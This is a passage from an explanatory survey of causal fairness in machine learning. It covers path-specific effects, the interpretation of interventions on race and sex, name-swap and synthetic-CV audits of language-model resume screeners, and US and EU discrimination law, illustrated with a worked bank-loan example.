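Each path accounts for half of the gap, but removing the indirect effect increases the loss five times as much, because W also carries information unrelated to S. A decision-maker who wanted the most fairness for the least added loss would start with the direct path. The split depends on the order of removal, though. Removing the indirect effect first would add 1.5 to the loss, and then removing the direct effect would add another 1.5. Plečko and Bareinboim show that their way of attributing the loss is equivalent to the Shapley value, a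 rule from game theory that averages over all possible orders. Here it would assign 1 to the direct path and 2 to the indirect path.

The predictor W − S has no total effect because its direct effect cancels its indirect effect. It is more accurate than the predictor without either effect because it keeps the part of W that is unrelated to S. Requiring zero total effect therefore sacrifices less accuracy than requiring zero effect along every path, but keeping that accuracy means using the protected attribute to offset its own influence.

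All of these losses of accuracy are measured against the recorded outcome. If the records reflect discrimination, a fair classifier should lose some accuracy. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own method in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. They designed the method for continuous attributes such as age. Comparing every pair of ages would be laborious, so they use derivatives, which measure how quickly a prediction changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed.

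Their method first trains an ordinary neural network. It then trains a copy to minimise

distance from the original predictions + λ₁ × |∂Ŷ/∂x| + λ₂ × |∂Ŷ/∂w − ∂Ŷ₀/∂w|.

Here x is the protected attribute, w is a legitimate input, and Ŷ₀ is the original network's prediction. The first penalty removes the attribute's direct influence, and the second preserves the influence of the legitimate input.

The second penalty matters because, when a network can't use x, training pushes it to recover the lost information from related inputs. In one simulation, the true outcome fell by 1 for each unit of x and rose by 1 for each unit of either of two legitimate inputs. A strong penalty on x alone removed its influence but also halved the influence of the legitimate inputs.

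Both penalties can reach zero only if the effect of w on the expected outcome is the same at every value of x. For example, if each earlier offence raised the risk of reoffending more for young defendants than for old ones, a predictor that did not use age could not reproduce that pattern, and the developer would have to compromise between the two penalties.

Edström and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, repeating the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data. They prohibited direct effects of race, sex and age but allowed effects through earlier offences and the degree of the charge. The tuned networks were less accurate than the original but similar to one another in accuracy. The network with the strongest weight on both penalties best preserved the influence of the legitimate inputs, but it also kept slightly more direct influence of the protected attributes. Because the method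 allows indirect effects here, it isn't designed to bring either the total effect or the risk difference to zero.

### Adjusting what a language model writes

Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language models, which may produce several related facts about a person at once. For example, an analyst might ask for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment and salary. Okanović and colleagues control such stories in five steps:

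1. A language model identifies the attributes in the request.
2. A statistical model estimates from survey data how those attributes go together in the population.
3. The system finds a causal graph in a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and the system adjusts the population data accordingly.
5. The system draws a set of attributes from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around them.

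The language model therefore determines the wording but not, for example, the salary. In step 4, the system recalculates each attribute in causal order, assuming that people's ranks stay the same. Some methods for counterfactual fairness make the same debatable assumption.

If the user chooses to remove the direct and indirect effects, the total effect becomes zero. Removing the spurious effect as well makes the risk difference zero.

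Okanović and colleagues tested the system with four language models, three US surveys and an artificial population. When they removed all three effects, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they exempted the effect of sex on salary through education, a larger gap remained, as intended. The system also works when someone supplies a salary and asks for the person's sex. Removing the effects then makes the answer independent of the salary among people of the same age.

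### Would everyone prefer a different policy?

One objection to causal fairness constraints is that they reduce utility unnecessarily. According to Plečko and Bareinboim's summary, Nilforoshan and colleagues showed in 2022 that a policy under such a constraint almost always has an alternative with higher utility and the same risk difference. Anyone who cares only about utility and the risk difference would prefer the alternative, whatever weight they give to each.

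Suppose the bank has 500 loans to offer its 1,000 applicants. As in the blind classifier's table, 200 members of group 1 and 300 members of group 0 have long credit histories. Suppose 90% of people with long histories and 60% of those with short ones would repay, regardless of region or religion. The bank could hold a lottery, which would block the effect of religion through credit history without using religion. The alternative is to apply different rules to the two groups.

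| Loans | Group 1, long | Group 1, short | Group 0, long | Group 0, short | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 100 of 200 | 150 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 100 of 200 | 375 |
| Different rules | 200 of 200 | 50 of 300 | 250 of 300 | 0 of 200 | 435 |

Both policies give 250 loans to each group, but the second results in 60 more repayments. A bank that wants repayments and a regulator that wants equal access to credit would both choose the second policy.

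The second policy also has a total effect of zero. If everyone were in group 1, 40% would have long histories and all of them would get loans, as would a sixth of the others, for a total of 50%. If everyone were in group 0, 60% would have long histories and five sixths of them would get loans, which is also 50%. In this example, the objection therefore applies to criteria that forbid an effect along each path or on each person, but not to zero total effect. If region also affected repayment, the total effect and the risk difference would be separate constraints, and a bank that dropped the constraint on total effect could usually find a better policy with the same risk difference.

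The objection depends on what people value. Under the second policy, an applicant with a short history has a one in six chance of a loan in group 1 and no chance in group 0. Someone who thinks religion shouldn't affect how people with identical files are treated has a reason to prefer the lottery, and anti-discrimination law may forbid the second policy. The gain of 60 repayments also depends on the estimated repayment rates being right. If past discrimination distorted the records behind those estimates, the gain could be smaller or disappear.

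Plečko and Bareinboim agree that causal fairness almost always reduces accuracy, so they measure how much accuracy blocking each path loses. A decision-maker can then exempt a path for business necessity if blocking it would reduce accuracy too much. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a justification of this kind. If credit history qualified for the exemption, the bank could lend to all 500 people with long histories, and 450 of them would repay. Group 1 would get 200 of the loans and group 0 would get 300.

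## What it means to intervene on race or sex

Intervening on religion is easy to imagine because people convert. But nobody can change the race an adult was born with, and someone born a different race would have had a different family and perhaps a different childhood. Several statisticians and philosophers have therefore argued that P(ŷ | do(s)) has no clear meaning when S is race or sex. If they are right, many of the total effects that researchers report for Adult and COMPAS need another interpretation.

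### Can race be a cause?

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland's slogan "No causation without manipulation" means that a cause must be something an experimenter could, at least in principle, assign. Coaching can cause a good exam mark because a teacher can coach one student and not another. Under this rule, "she did well because she is a woman" can only mean that women do better on average, since no experimenter can assign a student's sex. Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, applies the rule to race and concludes that researchers are wrong to read the coefficient for race in a regression as an effect.

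Holland still wants race in the analysis, because the effect of something manipulable may differ between racial groups. The loan example illustrates this with religion. Suppose the bank's blind classifier began to treat every short credit history as a long one. It would approve another 150 of the 500 members of group 1 (30 percentage points) and another 100 of the 500 members of group 0 (20 points). The 10-point difference equals the total effect of religion, because both arise from short histories being 20 points more common in group 1 and lowering the chance of approval by 50 points. But this calculation doesn't require changing anybody's religion, only how the bank scores credit histories, which the bank can do.

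Pearl and others reject Holland's rule. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) summarises their argument that something can be a cause even if we cannot manipulate it. The moon causes tides, for example, although nobody can move it.

Nobody can move the moon, but physics lets us calculate how the tides would change if it were farther away. We have no comparable theory for race. If a black defendant in Broward County had been white, we don't know whether the parents would have been white too, or whether the family would have lived on the same street. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, argues that when nobody can manipulate a property, claims about its effects are often unclear. On this view, "race causes poverty" depends on counterfactuals that nobody knows how to assess, and researchers should study the specific mechanisms that put a racial group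 at a disadvantage. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* leaves open whether race is a cause, arguing that data often violate the conditions for inferring that it is.

### Features that make up the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a different objection, which would apply even if people could change their sex at will. Causal graphs rely on modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others. In the Berkeley graph, sex influences the choice of department through one mechanism and admission through another. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst can imagine that everybody applies to the mathematics department and then change the sex listed on every form. The analyst must then assume that being a man or a woman would mean the same thing in a world where it had no influence on what people study.

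Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is with being Catholic. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Mass on Sundays and believing in papal infallibility. If the graph were modular, an analyst could make all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. They find this absurd because such practices and beliefs constitute the category, as hydrogen and oxygen constitute water. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

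They make the same claim about sex. More men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate mathematics with men. On their account, these facts are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, rather than separate effects of a physical trait.

They support this with an argument about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational, and perhaps wronging the applicants, but this differs from sex discrimination because attached earlobes have no social significance. It would be more like sex discrimination if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The social patterns that a causal graph presents as indirect effects of sex are therefore part of why the direct effect is objectionable.

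The argument undermines the split between direct and indirect effects more than it undermines the total effect. One version of the bank's classifier penalises members of group 1 by 4 points directly and by another 6 through their credit histories. If avoiding debt is part of belonging to group 1, and not a consequence of it, then a bank that penalises people for avoiding debt is penalising them for their religion, and it makes little sense to call only the 4 points direct discrimination. The total is still 10 points. But if growing up in region 1 were also part of belonging to the group, region would no longer be a confounder, and the total would change too.

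A defender of causal graphs can also distinguish between changing one person and changing everybody. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a Catholic who stops attending Mass may still be a Catholic, but deny that all Catholics could stop without changing the category. The defender can read the total effect as the average effect of changing one person at a time while the rest of society stays as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that data about individuals matter only as evidence of general relations between categories. That may be true in sociology, but it is unconvincing for an audit, because a rejected applicant has good reason to ask whether the classifier would have approved the same application from someone of the other sex.

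Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of what constitutes a category, though they only outline how these would work. Woodward shares some of their criticisms, including the one about modularity, but still considers causal analysis central to reducing racial inequality.

### Which version of the person?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, similarly criticize counterfactual fairness. Their example is Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university rejects. To find out whether her race was the cause, an analyst has to imagine a Nora who isn't Latina but is otherwise the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask which theory of race would allow this.

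- Racial sceptics believe that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Constructivists believe that history and relations of power created racial categories, so an analyst cannot detach Nora's race from its social setting.
- Biological essentialists treat race as a physical trait that someone could change on its own, but this theory is scientifically outdated.

They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the third theory. This conclusion dismisses constructivism too quickly. A constructivist can't change Nora's race while keeping all her social relations the same, but can still ask what would happen if an admissions officer thought she was white.

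Their second criticism is that similarity between possible worlds is vague. Philosophers often judge "if X had happened, Y would have happened" by considering the worlds most similar to ours in which X happens. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, yet a world in which the button failed would be far more like ours than one in which the missiles launched. In Nora's case, one analyst might keep her school the same and another her family's income, and they could reach opposite conclusions. Causal models don't remove this choice, because whoever draws the arrows decides what would stay the same.

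Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten questions for developers to answer before they use such counterfactuals, including which view of race they adopt and what they lose by turning race into a variable. The answers would show readers how race is defined in a causal model, though they would not make the model correct.

### Changing what a decision-maker perceives

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself, and discuss research on race in death penalty decisions. An experimenter can't change a defendant's race but could, in principle, change what a prosecutor believes about it. Gaebler and colleagues use the same idea in their study of charging decisions. The arrest happens before the prosecutor forms a belief about the defendant's race, so the belief can't have affected the arrest.

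Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, apply this approach to classifiers. Let Y(a) be the decision that a person would receive if the decision-maker perceived them, at a stated time, as belonging to group a. A process satisfies "causal parity" if

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0.

E is the average over the whole population, so this is the zero total effect condition with perceived group in place of actual group.

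As with arrests and charges, the result depends on where the analysis starts. If a company's interviewers give women unfairly low scores and a manager then hires whoever has the highest score, an analysis that starts with the manager's decision will find no effect of sex. But starting later makes it easier to find comparable men and women, because researchers know more about each candidate by then.

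The method also assumes that the treatment of one candidate doesn't affect the outcome of another. Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe a recruiter who has just seen three exceptional women. The recruiter may favour a fourth woman because the others were so good, or favour the next man because the company can't hire only women. A classifier that scores every file separately avoids this problem.

If the bank learns applicants' religion only when they apply, the effect of perceived religion is −0.04 for the classifier that penalises group 1 directly and zero for the blind classifier. The total effect is −0.10 for both. The effect of perceived religion is often the relevant one for legal responsibility. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that a lawsuit usually concerns one employer or institution, which may not be liable for everything that affected applicants before they applied.

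Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perception because people disagree about what race is, so "perceived race" also needs a definition. This objection is fair for human decision-makers. It is weaker for a classifier with an input labelled "race", because an auditor can change that entry. But a language model that reads a whole application may have no such input.

### Race as a bundle

Another reply is to stop treating race as a single thing. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide it into elements, which might include skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. They recommend two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures how they respond. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element, for instance black defendants with lighter and darker skin. Both estimate the effect of an element without having to change anyone's race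 as a whole.

For the bank's classifier, the result of an intervention depends heavily on which elements change together. The table again uses the version with a direct penalty of 4 points.

| What changes from group 0's to group 1's | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|
| The entry for religion | −0.04 |
| The entry and credit history | −0.10 |
| The entry, credit history and region | +0.14 |

The middle row is the total effect, because region comes before religion in the causal graph. The last row equals the risk difference. Few people would say that region is part of a religion, but the corresponding question about race is much harder. If segregation determined where black and white families could live, a child's neighbourhood could be seen as a confounder or as part of what it meant to be black or white in that city. We cannot tell from the data which view is right, and the sign of the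 effect may depend on it.

### Equalising other conditions

A researcher can also imagine changing people's living conditions instead of their race. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) consider a regression that includes race and early-life socioeconomic status. Under suitable assumptions, the coefficient for race is the inequality that would remain if early-life status had the same distribution in every racial group. Adding adult status to the regression then shows how much of that remaining inequality would disappear if society equalised adult status too. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) explain that they wanted an interpretation that didn't require a hypothetical change to race.

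In the loan example, region can stand in for early-life status. If half of each religious group had grown up in each region, the gap would be −0.10. This matches the total effect because the backdoor formula uses the same weights. But the intervention is now on region, so the result is a forecast about policy. It holds only if growing up in a different region would change people's approval rates in line with the table. For the blind classifier, also equalising credit histories would remove the remaining 10 points.

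VanderWeele and Robinson also consider a broader reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. This comes closer to intervening on race, but it requires adequate control for confounding and the assumption that someone could manipulate all four.

### Measuring disparity without an intervention

*The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) removes the hypothetical intervention. A researcher chooses the "allowable" covariates, meaning characteristics whose unequal distribution doesn't make the gap inequitable. The researcher then samples people so that these covariates have the same distribution in each group, and compares the groups' outcomes.

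Their example is the control of high blood pressure among black and white patients of a US health system. If the black patients are younger, and blood pressure is harder to control at older ages, the overall rates could hide obstacles that black patients face, such as living far from a pharmacy. Treating age as allowable reveals these obstacles. Poverty isn't allowable here because it may be one of the reasons for the disparity.

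In the bank example, a researcher who considers region allowable could draw 100 applicants from each group in each region. The bank would have approved about 80 of the 200 from group 1 and 100 of the 200 from group 0. The gap is again −0.10, but here it simply describes similar applicants. If the researcher considered nothing allowable, the disparity would be the risk difference, +0.14.

Jackson and colleagues note that randomly assigning perceived race would give a different answer, because it would balance the groups on everything else, including poverty, and so remove part of the disparity they want to measure. They also view selection effects more favourably than many researchers who study police records do. If the people in the data form a meaningful population, such as the patients of one health system, a gap that arises from who became a patient can count as part of the disparity.

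The next table compares what these approaches estimate for the version of the bank's classifier with a direct penalty.

| Approach | What it changes | Result for the bank | Same as P(ŷ \| do(s))? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Religion and whatever depends on it | −0.10 | Yes |
| Perceived attribute | What the bank believes when people apply | −0.04 | No, unless S means perceived religion |
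| Bundle of elements | The chosen element | Depends on the element | No |
| Equalised conditions | Where people grew up | −0.10 | No, although the formula can match |
| Target study | Nothing | −0.10 if region is allowable | No |

An author who reports −0.10 as "the effect of race" in a study like this may therefore have good evidence for one of the weaker claims. Often the author could keep the number and would only need to reword the conclusion.

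### Swapping names in an application

To test a language model that screens job applicants, auditors can submit the same application twice with a different name or different pronouns. This is the input-level test, and when auditors change the name, it estimates P(ŷ | do(name)).

A name is only a signal, however. Weinberger observes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many experiments on racial discrimination manipulate a signal of race, not race itself. What counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and normative question. A name may also suggest somebody's age, class or religion. Pronouns suggest fewer of these traits, but they don't signal race. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) notes that because researchers can't assign race at random, they have to translate experimental results into evidence about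 discrimination.

The best-known name experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, which sent employers CVs with different names. Rahmattalabi and Xiang say that it measured only discrimination through names, and that changing applicants' zip codes would have given a different result. In 2024, Huy Nghiem and co-workers ran a similar experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, using 320 first names associated with particular races and genders. The models tended to favor applicants with names typical of white women, and their salary recommendations for equally qualified applicants differed by up to 5% between groups.

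Such differences are good evidence that a model responds to names. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence of equal treatment, because a name swap leaves the rest of the application unchanged. If discrimination at school or at work has left women with less experience, a model that scores experienced applicants higher will reproduce that disadvantage whatever the name on the application. A name swap misses this, just as editing the entry for religion misses the blind bank's use of credit history.

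Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure these other paths as well. They generated 60,884 artificial CVs for five occupations, rather than swapping names on fixed CVs, with characteristics correlated roughly as they are in the US population. Sex, race, age, education and state come from a 2023 census survey of employed people aged 18 to 44. Years of experience come from a statistical model trained on a long-running household survey. First names depend on sex and age, and surnames on race. A fixed set of rules then turns each profile into a CV.

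Four language models scored the CVs as text and four scored them as images, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in both sets. Each model rated the applicant's suitability for a job from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues divided the effect of sex or race on the score into a part through education and experience ("business necessity"), a part through name and address ("redlining"), and a remaining direct part. The 120 cases covered five occupations, two protected attributes, three CV formats and four models for each format. Yu and colleagues counted an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

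| Finding | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the CV did not state race or sex | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancelled, leaving no clear total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect only through education and experience | 6 of 120 |
| Effect only through name and address | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and name or address | 53 of 120 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the 49 direct effects arise because models infer race or sex from other entries, such as names. But an effect that works through names should count as indirect in their graph. If a CV doesn't state someone's sex, and the rules that generate it use only the other variables, the model has no direct access to sex. A likely explanation is that the estimation sorts categories with many values into broader groups. If it did this to first names, men's and women's names could fall into the same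 group, and whatever the model learned from the exact name would then appear as a direct effect. The 49 cases probably show that deleting race and sex from a CV isn't enough, but they are poor evidence that either affects the model's output other than through the CV's contents.

The six cancellations are a warning to anyone who relies on total effects, although an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the effect is zero. The counts record only how often a path mattered and omit the size of its effect. The result for photographs is clearer. Adding an artificial profile photo to the CV noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. Here the direct path is real, because the photo contains information about the applicant's appearance that the model can use. The tested models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are well behind the best models of late 2026,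 so the results are weak evidence about current screening systems.

The labels for the paths also need care. An employer can't establish business necessity just by showing that a gap runs through years of experience; the job must require that experience. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their division of the paths reflects one reading of US law and that other settings may need another.

### What the law asks

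Disparate treatment, one of the two main theories of discrimination in US employment law, concerns whether an employer treated someone worse because of a protected attribute. Courts often ask a but-for question, which is whether the decision would have been the same if the person had been of another race or sex. This question is closer to the input-level test or the effect of a perceived attribute than to the total effect, because the court doesn't consider how the person's whole life would have differed from birth.

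The but-for question still requires choosing what to hold constant. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) included the cases of two men who said their employers had fired them for being gay. The US Supreme Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. Only the man would lose his job, so the firing depended on sex. If the Court had instead held attraction to one's own sex constant, it would have compared a gay man with a lesbian, and both might have lost their jobs. Both comparisons change sex but can give different answers, which is the kind of ambiguity that Kasirzadeh and Smart describe.

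The law doesn't always require a but-for cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination, also covers decisions in which race or sex was "a motivating factor" alongside others. Suppose a model deducts five points from women's scores, and one applicant falls 20 points below the cut-off. Her sex counted against her, even though changing the entry for sex wouldn't have got her the job.

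A disparate impact claim starts with the observed gap, often assessed by the 80% rule. The claimant has to connect the gap with a particular practice, and the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm. The causal question is therefore how the gap would change if the employer stopped using the practice. Nobody has to imagine changing an applicant's race, so Holland's objection doesn't apply. If similar rules governed the bank's loans, group 0 could cite its approval rate of 38%, against 52% for group 1, and challenge the use of region. Group 1 would have no such gap to cite and would need to single out the scoring of credit histories.

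In April 2025, an executive order directed US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. Neither measure repealed the part of Title VII that lets workers bring disparate-impact claims, because only Congress can do that.

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court applied British law based on the EU rules to a promotion test that older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed less often, for reasons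 nobody knew. The court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did.
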